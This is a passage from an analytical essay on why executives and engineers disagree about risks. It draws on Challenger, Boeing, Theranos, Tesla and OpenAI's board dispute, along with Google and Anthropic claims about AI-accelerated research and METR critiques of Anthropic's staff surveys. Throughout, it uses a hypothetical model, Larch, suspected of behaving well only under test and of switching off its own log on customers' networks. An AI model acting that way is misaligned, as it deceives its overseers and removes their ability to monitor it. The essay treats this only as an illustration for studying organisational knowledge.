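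The commission thought that telling Aldrich would probably have stopped the launch, but this isn't certain. After the accident, it was much easier for everyone to believe that they would have opposed the launch. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all Thiokol's engineers were opposed. But he admitted hearing on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had at first advised waiting for 53°F. He didn't pass this on because he had seen a signed document reversing the advice.

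### Vaughan's reading

The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought the decision had its roots in the years before the teleconference. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, describes a sequence that NASA and Thiokol had gone through many times. Engineers noticed damage to an O-ring and formally treated it as a sign of increased risk. They analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew. Its safe return then counted in favour of accepting similar damage the next time. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that a group gradually comes to accept a fault it once treated as a warning.

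Feynman found something similar in the main engines. The US Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure when it certified engines. Cracks kept appearing in the shuttle's blades, and NASA eventually counted only a completely broken blade as a failure in its case for safety. By that definition, no engine had failed. Feynman compared taking comfort from earlier flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

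Vaughan found that engineers and managers had accepted the O-ring risk together, which is the finding hardest to reconcile with a story of wise engineers and managers who wouldn't listen. Engineers did the analyses that made the damage seem tolerable, and Thiokol repeatedly recommended flying. Boisjoly's own testimony fits this. One of the charts he showed the night before the launch gave the reasons for continuing to fly despite the damage, and he described a test result on it as "my comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". Some engineers had become seriously worried during 1985, but Boisjoly opposed this launch because the cold was well outside anything the boosters had flown in. For much of the shuttle's history, engineers and managers largely shared the same mistaken belief about the O-rings.

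Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of work and reporting rules hide information without anyone intending it. Aldrich's testimony gives an example. NASA required each project to log every anomaly seen in flight and send it to his office, but the booster project had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it didn't report the erosion. Marshall and headquarters arranged the money to build and test new versions of the joint directly with each other, and Aldrich didn't see that either. In July 1985, after worse damage than usual, Mulloy placed a formal restriction on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the restriction or the waivers.

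The missing anomaly reports show how the two ideas connect. Once a group has accepted a fault, it has no reason to report it, so people further up lose the chance to question that decision. A direct line from engineers to the chief executive would not have helped much at that stage, because the engineers would mostly have offered reassurance. It might have helped on the last night, when some of them had changed their minds.

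### Software, hospitals and Boeing

Studies of software projects give a better idea than *Challenger* of how often reports mislead superiors. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, studied project managers' progress reports. An article by Keil and colleagues, reposted on Shyam's Slide Share Presentations (2014), describes a study of 56 experienced managers who wrote biased reports 60 per cent of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so out of 100 reports, more than 40 made the project look better than it was and fewer than 20 made it look worse.

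This is decent evidence that reports lean towards good news, at least in that small group. The pessimistic reports matter too, because a manager might exaggerate trouble to get more staff or to look impressive later, and an executive who believed every such report would be too gloomy. A summary of the same research in Carrier Management (2014) adds that more powerful project leaders get less accurate reports, and that executives often ignore bad news when they do get it, a problem better reporting would not fix.

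Hospital surveys have much larger samples. Sara Singer and colleagues (2003), in *The Culture of Safety*, sent a questionnaire to 6,312 staff at 15 Californian hospitals, and just under half replied. Front-line workers' answers pointed to safety problems more often than senior managers' did. Singer, Falwell and colleagues (2008), in *Patient Safety Climate in US Hospitals*, repeated the comparison with 18,361 people at 92 hospitals. The rate of answers pointing to problems was 4.8 percentage points higher among front-line workers than among senior managers, or about 1.4 times as high, which implies rates of roughly 17 and 12 per cent. Supervisors' rate was in between, and the gap was wider among nurses than among doctors.

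The ordering is consistent with warnings weakening a little at each level, but the gap is modest, and most answers at every level were not worrying. The surveys also don't show the cause. Senior managers might rate safety higher because nobody tells them about near misses, because they spend less time on the wards, or because they are in effect rating their own work.

The findings about Boeing bear more directly on how warnings weaken on their way up. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered a review by outside experts. The resulting report, the FAA's 2024 *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, drew on more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, seven surveys, over 4,000 pages of company documents and meetings at six Boeing locations. The panel observed "a disconnect" between senior management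 and other staff on safety culture.

Boeing had launched a confidential reporting system called Speak Up in 2019. Employees told the panel they doubted it was really anonymous and preferred to take problems to their managers. But managers didn't consistently enter those problems in the company's safety system, so a concern could stop one level up. The panel couldn't establish whether anyone resolved these problems systematically. Some managers could also end up investigating complaints from their own reporting line while controlling the pay and promotion of the people involved. Employees who filed a report often never learned the outcome.

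Messages also weakened on the way down. Many employees didn't know about the safety programmes that senior management had been promoting, which accounted for part of the disconnect, and others expected the programmes not to last. The panel gave no figure for the size of the disconnect, relied mainly on qualitative methods, and noted that some interviewees had mentioned a briefing from Boeing's lawyers before their interviews. Even so, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

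### Good news should travel better

If warnings weaken on their way up, executives should know a model's good results better than its bad ones. Someone could test this at the company that makes Larch by picking ten flattering findings and ten embarrassing ones that its engineers consider equally important, then asking executives which they had heard of. If they had heard of nine flattering findings and four embarrassing ones, that would fit this view. Hearing of six of each would fit better with ordinary summarising, which loses details whether or not anyone minds reporting them.

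A little laboratory evidence supports such a lopsided result. In one of the experiments that Dibble described in 2008, 114 people had to report a high, middling or low test score to a stranger. They hesitated least over high scores, more over middling ones and most over low ones. People may therefore be eager to share good news as well as slow to share bad news, and either tendency would skew what an executive hears.

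The gap should also shrink where reporting feels safe. In the four studies of trust that Barndt reviewed, people who trusted their superior reported more openly, though one of the researchers found that even trusting subordinates held back unfavourable information. The medium may matter too. INFORMS's *Delivering Bad News by E-Mail Is More Accurate, Less Painful, Study Suggests* (1999) describes an experiment with 117 students at Boston University, in which those who used e-mail delivered bad news more accurately than those who spoke to the recipient.

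Skipping levels of management should also help because the message has fewer chances to get lost, which is largely why Downs recommended it. But Speak Up also bypassed managers, and employees who distrusted it went to their managers anyway, so a fair test would have to compare channels that people actually use. It would also have to record what executives thought after the warning reached them. If they read the researcher's own account of Larch, understood it and still expected the log to stay on, as Mulloy and Hardy still thought the O-rings would hold, then lost messages did not cause the gap.

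## The view that executives know the facts and say something else

Suppose the warning about the hypothetical model Larch reaches the chief executive intact. He finds the researcher's account convincing and privately estimates a 3 per cent chance that Larch will switch off its log on a customer's network. A week later he tells a conference that in 1,000 test runs Larch never touched its log. That is true, but the audience takes it to mean that the log is safe. An engineer watching the video concludes that the chief executive doesn't understand the risk.

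On this third view, many apparent belief gaps arise because engineers compare their own private beliefs with executives' public statements, which executives tailor to investors, recruits, rivals and regulators. A better briefing wouldn't change what these executives say, because they already know the facts.

### Words that cost nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can hold the speaker to it. Listeners discount cheap talk because a speaker with bad news could say the same thing as one with good news.

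Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Larch is ready to defend customers' networks, and the chief executive then announces that it is. He would certainly say so if it were true. If the investor thinks he would also say so nine times in ten if it were false, her estimate should rise only to about 32 per cent. But if the risk of being taken to court for a false announcement would reduce that to one time in ten, the same announcement should raise her estimate to about 81 per cent.

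The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can carry some information when the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing, and that it carries less as their interests diverge. An executive has some reason to be frank with a recruit who would quit on discovering the truth, and less with an investor who is about to buy shares. Claims about how well a company understands its models' internals are particularly easy to exaggerate, since few outsiders can check them.

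One way to test this view is to compare what an executive tells different audiences. An executive who knows the facts and slants them should sound more confident to investors than to regulators in the same month, while one who is simply overconfident should sound about equally confident to everyone.

### Arranging not to be told

Some executives suspect a fact but arrange not to be told it, which is called deliberate ignorance. If Larch's chief executive asks the head of safety to send only final recommendations and to keep "the log business" out of writing, he can later say truthfully that he never saw the evidence. This differs from the mum effect, in which the subordinate decides to withhold the information.

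American law treats some deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that a person believe a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness isn't enough, so an executive who never thought to ask about the log wouldn't count as knowing what was in it.

An experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007 suggests that deliberate ignorance is common even when little is at stake. Students could take $6 or $5 for themselves. When they could see that taking $6 would leave another person with $1 instead of $5, only about a quarter took it. Other students had to click a button to see how their choice would affect the other person, and 44 per cent didn't, although clicking was free. Some may have been incurious, but many presumably guessed what they might find.

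### Theranos and Tesla

Theranos, a Californian company, said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Prosecutors charged its founder and chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, with fraud, and her trial began in 2021. The laboratory's former director, Adam Rosendorff, testified that before the tests went on sale in Walgreens pharmacies in 2013, he had told her they weren't ready. Jurors also saw an email in which he asked her to delay the launch. In her own testimony, Holmes admitted putting the logos of two drug companies on reports about Theranos's technology that those companies hadn't written. She also acknowledged that Theranos ran tests on altered versions of other manufacturers' machines and kept this from business partners, saying it did so to protect a trade secret.

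In January 2022 the jury convicted Holmes on four counts concerning investors, which required it to find that she had intended to defraud them. It acquitted her on four counts concerning patients and couldn't agree on three others. Holmes and her laboratory staff both knew which machines the company was using, but she told investors something else. The evidence is much less clear about whether she believed the technology would eventually work. She said she did, and the jury didn't have to reject that claim to convict her.

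Tesla's case looks similar at first. In January 2021 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors he was highly confident that the company's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a human that year. California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Tesla about such forecasts on a call in March. According to the department's memo, CJ Moore, who directed the software for Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, replied that Musk's forecast did not match "engineering reality". Tesla's cars were then at Level 2, where a human must supervise the driving constantly. Musk was talking about Level 5, where a car can drive itself anywhere.

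The memo shows that an executive's public words differed from an engineer's assessment, but not what Musk believed. Tesla's staff explained the difference to the regulator by saying that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement. They couldn't say whether that rate would get the cars to Level 5 by the end of the year. They also said that higher levels of automation would need about one or two million miles between driver interventions. If drivers in March 2021 had been taking over, say, once every 100 miles, reaching a million would have taken about 13 doublings, or one every three weeks for the rest of the year. Someone excited by rapid improvement might sincerely believe this would happen, even if an engineer who knew why the last few doublings had been hard might not.

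Tesla also had a reason to sound modest when Moore spoke to California's regulator, just as it had a reason to sound bold to investors. The state requires permits and reports from companies that test self-driving cars on its roads, but Level 2 systems are exempt. Moore's caution was justified, since the year ended without a Level 5 Tesla, but Musk may have believed his own forecast. Showing that he knew better would require the kind of evidence prosecutors had against Holmes, such as an email warning him or his own admission.

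### What OpenAI's board was told

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, explained her reasons on a podcast in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported her claim that for years Altman had been "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and in some cases lying outright to the board. She said the directors had learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* also reports her claim that Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so the board could hardly tell how well they worked.

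Altman said publicly that he disagreed very significantly with Toner's recollection. He said that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, that the model behind it had already been available for about eight months, and that the board had heard plenty about the company's release plans. This defence is reasonable but limited. Altman obviously knew about the launch, so the dispute is over whether he knew it was important, and hardly anyone predicted how popular ChatGPT would be.

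The safety approvals are a better test, because a director could check them against a record. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. If this account is right, Altman's statement was false, but it is harder to say whether he knew that. A busy chief executive might have garbled what someone told him, much as Kevin Weil seems to have garbled the news about the Erdős problems. A single false statement could be either a lie or a mistake, but a long run of them that all made OpenAI look more careful than it was would be difficult to explain as confusion.

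Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, believed he had found such a run. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #16* that Sutskever assembled about seventy pages of Slack messages and other material on Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and sent it to fellow directors as disappearing messages. The New Yorker described the memos in an April 2026 article, which Tech Brew summarised. The article also drew on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before becoming Anthropic's chief executive. One of Sutskever's memos began with a list of what he considered Altman's consistent habits, starting with "Lying". Amodei had privately concluded that the problem with OpenAI was "Sam himself". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's more careful description, "an accumulation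 of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

Sutskever later said, in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that most of the screenshots in the Altman memo had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He said he had fully believed what she told him but now realised that he had known some of it only at second hand. This weakens the memo as evidence but doesn't refute it. Murati had reason to know a good deal, and Fortune (2025) lists her with Sutskever among the executives who reportedly questioned whether Altman was suitable for the role.

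Sutskever, Murati and Amodei were all executives themselves, so the dispute doesn't divide neatly by rank. It is mainly about whether one executive told the others, and the board, what he knew. In 2024, OpenAI's new board chair replied to Toner that the company was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter. The chair pointed to an outside law firm's review, which had found that the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or the pace of development. The review produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. Companies often have ordinary legal reasons for not writing such findings down, but outsiders have only the board's description of them.

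Tech Brew's summary includes two cases where public promises are easier to compare with private facts. OpenAI's charter promised that if another developer came close to building safe, human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. According to Amodei's notes, he made this clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, then discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. The New Yorker reported that the team got around 1 or 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI had given itself four years to deliver, so a slow start could have been innocent, but it dissolved the team within a year.

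Altman may have meant the promise when he made it. He told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", which sounds more like a difference in values than a hidden belief about danger. Both promises still show how easy such statements are to make. The public heard "a fifth" in 2023 and learned what the team had actually received only through a leak nearly three years later.

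### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026 for its new model, has a section headed "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of making better models, including the parts that AI doesn't do. About six weeks later, the *Financial Times* interviewed Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

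These statements can both be true, because something can contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up. Suppose a lab's models gained 10 points a month on some test last year. This year the easy improvements have run out, and without AI's help the models would gain only 6. If AI adds the other 4, it is a major factor, accounting for 40 per cent of the progress, but the pace is the same as last year.

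Google's figures are compatible with this. According to figures from the Argon report published in The News International, AI wrote over 75 per cent of the lab's production code, and the share of code changes with roughly that much AI involvement rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September. But around 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. An engineer could fairly say that AI now writes most of the code but that the pace of work still depends on people.

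Timing might also explain part of the difference. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so Kavukcuoglu had seen results that weren't available for the October report.

The interview is harder to reconcile with the report on one point. In an Arabic version, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (2026), Morris paraphrases Kavukcuoglu as attributing both a recent leap in capabilities and a faster release schedule to self-improvement. A faster schedule needn't mean faster progress, since a company can release smaller improvements more often, but a leap in capabilities would. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the October report had attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. The remark that Morris quotes directly is close to that explanation. Kavukcuoglu said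 that nothing had changed overnight, and that investments the lab had chosen six or seven months earlier were gradually producing results. Since the claim about self-improvement appears only in Morris's paraphrase, some of the contradiction may come from the reporting.

Still, each statement leans the way you would expect given its audience. If a safety report found rapid acceleration, it could bring demands for stronger safeguards. The interview came a month after Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day because investors disliked its plan to spend $205 billion on AI. In August, a research firm had declared Gemini finished. An executive in that position has good reason to say that the lab's models improve themselves. This mildly supports the view that executives slant what they say. The evidence would be much stronger if Kavukcuoglu's internal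 messages from November agreed with the October report.

Anthropic made a similar claim in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. It wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). That threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The filing was meant for investors, but they can sue over false statements in it.

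By then outsiders had already spent a few months investigating the same question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its central conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, which would make the filing a slight understatement.

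In this case, a company's public statement roughly matched what people with inside access found, which is evidence against assuming that executives always oversell. However, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, which weakens the check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) called the redaction irresponsible and contrasted it with OpenAI and Google, which had published internal data showing their models completing much shorter research tasks than popular forecasts implied. Those figures are easier to believe because the companies gained little by publishing such unflattering results.

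### Are the warnings marketing too?

Executives also say frightening things about AI, which some critics regard as advertising. If they are right, executives are privately less worried than they sound. A company that warns that its model could break into a bank is also telling potential customers that the model is capable. Strict rules for dangerous models may suit large developers, who can afford to comply, and talk of great danger may attract recruits who want their work to matter.

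The critics' case would be stronger if executives' warnings faded when somebody proposed acting on them. In May 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. The superalignment team's shortage of computing power is also consistent with the critics' view, since a company that took its own warnings seriously might have found the chips. But Altman could have changed his mind about regulation, perhaps because of competition from China, without becoming any less worried about AI.

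Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei wrote of his concern about a race between developers in private notes from 2019, when he had no company of his own to promote. The timing counts against the critics, as does the fact that neither man was addressing customers. Both make it unlikely that the two men invented their fears for commercial reasons, though they can't show that the men still hold those fears as strongly now that both run companies worth vast sums.

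Engineers' own beliefs are also a problem for the critics. If executives exaggerate the danger, the people who work on the models should be less alarmed than their leaders sound. The employees who spoke to Mills, however, complained that their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Those employees may not be typical, but critics who call the warnings pure salesmanship have to explain why so many insiders consider them inadequate.

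Giving up money to act on a warning is better evidence of sincerity than repeating it. OpenAI gave up some revenue when it slowed Astra's release in August because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous. But it also got headlines about how powerful Astra was, so even this isn't conclusive. Cancelling a profitable model without telling anyone would be more convincing, but outsiders would rarely hear of it. Many warnings are probably both sincere and good for business. In those cases, marketing explains when an executive gives the warning and how dramatically, but not why the executive believes it.

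### What private papers should show

If executives know the facts and say something else, their private documents and testimony should match engineers' beliefs better than their public statements do. At the company that makes Larch, an investigator could collect everything the chief executive wrote or said about the log in one month, remove the names and dates, and ask independent readers to infer from each passage how likely he thought failure was. Suppose the engineers' average is 3 per cent. If readers infer about the same probability from the chief executive's emails but one near zero from his speeches, he knew the risk. If they infer a probability near zero from both, he probably believed what he said, and distance from the work or a softened warning would explain the gap better.

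Holmes's case passes this kind of test, at least on which machines Theranos used. Nobody has published the documents that would settle Musk's case. Most of the private OpenAI papers that have come out are other people's descriptions of Altman, and Sutskever wrote his to persuade the board to act, so his were also written for an audience. Lawsuits and leaks also bring out damaging documents more often than dull ones, and how many documents leak depends partly on how well the law protects whistleblowers.

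The comparison would not detect deliberate ignorance, because an executive who had arranged not to be told would have no incriminating emails. The investigator would have to look at the questions the executive asked. If he sent the head of safety forty queries that month about Larch's running costs, test scores and launch date, but none about the log after the researcher first raised it, his failure to ask about it would be a reason for suspicion.

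## The view that engineers misjudge models too

The interpretability researcher who suspects that the hypothetical model Larch behaves well only during tests could be wrong. She wouldn't be surprised if it switched off its log in 30 of 1,000 runs on a customer's network. The chief executive has heard both her argument and the results from the team running trials with Larch's first customers, where the model switched off the log twice in 4,000 runs. At the rate she fears, it would have done so about 120 times. She has never seen the trial results because the customers insisted on confidentiality, so he has the better estimate of how often Larch switches off the log, even though she understands its internals far better than he does.

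Engineers may misjudge models too, whereas the other explanations mostly treat engineers' beliefs as roughly correct and focus on why executives think or say something different. Working closely with a model teaches an engineer about her own part of the work, but not necessarily about anything else. An executive may know less about each part but hear from teams the engineer never meets. Two engineers on different teams may also disagree with each other more than either disagrees with the chief executive. All of this can be true even if executives are right no more often than engineers.

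### Asking staff whether Claude could do a colleague's job

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its engineers to judge a model and published the results. Until early 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Anthropic would then have to explain why the model was unlikely to do serious harm by pursuing goals of its own.

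At first the company relied mainly on automated tests to show that a model fell short. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also asked a handful of researchers whether the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher, and none thought so. By November, Claude Opus 4.5 was scoring close to the level at which the tests could no longer show that a model fell short, so staff opinion began to matter more.

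For that model, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool, Claude Code. They spent over two hours trying the model on their own work and then answered the same question about a junior researcher. Anthropic's rule was to consider the threshold uncrossed if fewer than half said yes and the median estimated productivity gain was below threefold. None of the 18 thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats. The median estimate was that the model doubled productivity.

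Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a survey with a different sample and question. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, so the company based its decision mainly on the survey. Anthropic chose 16 technical staff from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because the heaviest users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. But the company acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

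The question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in the respondent's field after three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and access to other programs). Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

### What happened to the five other answers

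Anthropic contacted the three who had said "likely" and the two who had said "already". Several of their answers looked inconsistent. For example, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, and others thought it had barely sped up their own work. Anthropic reported that each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It summarized the survey as showing that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

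This could be a good example of engineers misjudging a model. A person who says a model can replace a researcher, but can't do a researcher's week of work, has probably misread the question or answered too quickly. But Anthropic didn't go back to the eleven who had said "unlikely", so its follow-up could lower the count of people who thought the model was ready but not raise it. One of those eleven might have been picturing a senior researcher's job, or might never have tried the model with good tools. On one automated test, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffolding and 427 times faster with an experimental version, which most staff may never have used.

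The five may also have been right about their own work. The question concerned each respondent's field, and a model might be able to replace a junior researcher who runs well-defined experiments but not one who maintains an old and badly documented system. Both the "already" and "unlikely" answers would then be accurate, and the respondents should not have come to agree, however much they talked.

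Five of the 16, or 31 per cent, first answered "likely" or "already". If Anthropic had picked the 16 at random from its technical staff, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all technical staff who would first have given one of those answers would run from roughly 14 to 56 per cent. The sample wasn't random, so the uncertainty is greater than even this wide range implies. If all 16 had answered "unlikely" from the start, the same method would still have allowed for up to 19 per cent of staff disagreeing. A larger sample would narrow these ranges, but it would only measure how many engineers believe something, which is a poor guide to whether it is true if they are all guessing about tools nobody has built yet.

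Anthropic could have published the five yes answers as they stood and reached the same conclusion. Under its November rule, five yeses out of 16 and a median estimate of doubled productivity would have been low enough to rule out the threshold. It had set no such rule for Opus 4.6, saying only that it would expect many yeses, across most or all kinds of work, for a model that had crossed the threshold.

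The system card did give all the original answers, and Anthropic called its case weaker than for any earlier model. Anthropic also prepared the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, so less depended on the survey than its role in the decision suggests. But anyone who read only the summary would have missed that nearly a third of the engineers first answered differently, much as readers of Kevin Weil's post missed what "open" meant on the Erdős website.

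### METR's objections

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used the same survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the survey questions and other unpublished material, found that the survey couldn't support this conclusion.

METR's most damaging objection was that the lowest answer option, "unlikely within three months", covered any chance below 50 per cent. An engineer who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at one in a thousand. If all 16 had put the chance at 45 per cent, Anthropic could still have reported that none believed the model met the threshold, even though a 45 per cent chance is not very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1 per cent or letting people write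 any number.

METR also doubted that engineers could answer accurately even with better answer options, because its own research had found that they judge AI's effect on their work poorly. It was especially sceptical that engineers who had spent little time with a model could guess the most it could do with improved tools. This objection best supports the view that engineers misjudge models, since a neutral question with finer answer options wouldn't fix the problem.

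The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, the safety level linked to the threshold, and its opening line described staff's answers as one of the main inputs on whether the model had reached that threshold. The key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording might encourage answers that made the model look less capable. It had a similar concern about Anthropic contacting only the five, because they might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey, but the summaries it saw gave it no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. METR rated the wording, the follow-up and the small sample as minor problems.

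One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, some only after a conversation, and one didn't say. METR dropped this criticism from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

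METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. So Anthropic's leadership seems to have reached the right conclusion from a poor survey, and the engineers who first said "likely" or "already" seem to have been wrong, unless they meant something else.

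Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, which is a reason to treat METR's agreement with some caution. But Anthropic removed nothing from the review, which was quite critical of the company.

METR also pointed out that progress could speed up enormously without full automation, if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. A survey about replacing a colleague wouldn't measure this, however accurately the engineers answered it.

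### Mythos Preview and the fourfold estimate

On 7 April, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the company decided not to release generally. By then Anthropic had changed its threshold. To meet it, a model now had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or cause the dramatic acceleration that Anthropic later mentioned in its S-1.

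Anthropic still asked 18 staff about the entry-level job. One thought Mythos Preview could already do it, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of qualifying after three months of scaffolding work. This time the company published the answers without contacting the respondents, though it suspected that talking to them would lower the numbers. METR had sent the company a draft list of objections to the earlier survey two weeks before, which may have influenced that decision.

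Five of 18 is 28 per cent, slightly less than the 31 per cent for Opus 4.6 before the follow-up. You would expect a much stronger model to get more yes answers. The questions and samples differed a little, but the simplest explanation is that surveys this small can't detect even a large change. The confidence interval for five of 18 runs from about 13 to 51 per cent.

The company's decision rested mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, whom this report counts as an executive. The officer had talked to employees and watched how they used the model, and concluded that it was nowhere near replacing researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The officer therefore rated the model's abilities lower than some of the engineers using it did. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to show to outsiders, who have to take much of it on trust.

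Anthropic asked technical staff how productive they were with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. METR describes this as a Slack poll of 130 people. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean (an average that limits the effect of extreme answers) of about four times their productivity without AI. Anthropic said it took the result seriously and that it matched the company's own experience of the model.

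Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that outsiders could not tell what "4x" meant. It might mean that the model helped as much as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as in code. Or it might mean something much weaker, that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. The post guessed that the multiplier in the first sense was about 1.55, and that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

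METR (2026) gives an example of how someone can honestly report working nearly four times as fast with AI while getting little more of value done. The person spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up, and four hours using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 156 hours (36 plus 120), so the person could accurately report working 3.9 times as fast. But nobody would have spent three weeks on the website without AI, and it may be worth very little.

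METR surveyed 349 technical workers, few of them at AI companies, between February and April. Their median estimate was that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR looked closely at seven people who gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

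METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined. They knew about its earlier findings on how badly people estimate such gains, and METR tentatively guessed that this had made them more accurate, though it may have made them too cautious. This difference is between workplaces, not ranks. METR also recommended that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people using the tools, because managers are more used to judging what a tool is worth. If METR is right, some distance from the work could improve a person's estimate.

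Redwood Research also wanted surveys of employees, managers and leaders, preferably run by a third party. But it cared more about hearing from people who had thought hard about what the question meant than about getting an unbiased sample. METR had criticised Anthropic's survey partly for being small. Both concerns are reasonable, but a company that asks only its best-informed staff will be surveying a small group that probably shares its assumptions.

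### From a faster engineer to faster progress

Even a perfect estimate of engineers' productivity wouldn't show how much faster AI was improving, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the pace would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it had observed.

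Redwood Research's author thought this was far too high. In the post's rough model, the rate of progress in AI research is labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where labour is how many times faster everyone works. If everyone works four times as fast with the same computing power, research moves 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. The author attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress becomes ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75, times as fast. For overall progress to double, everyone would need to work only about 5.3 times as fast.

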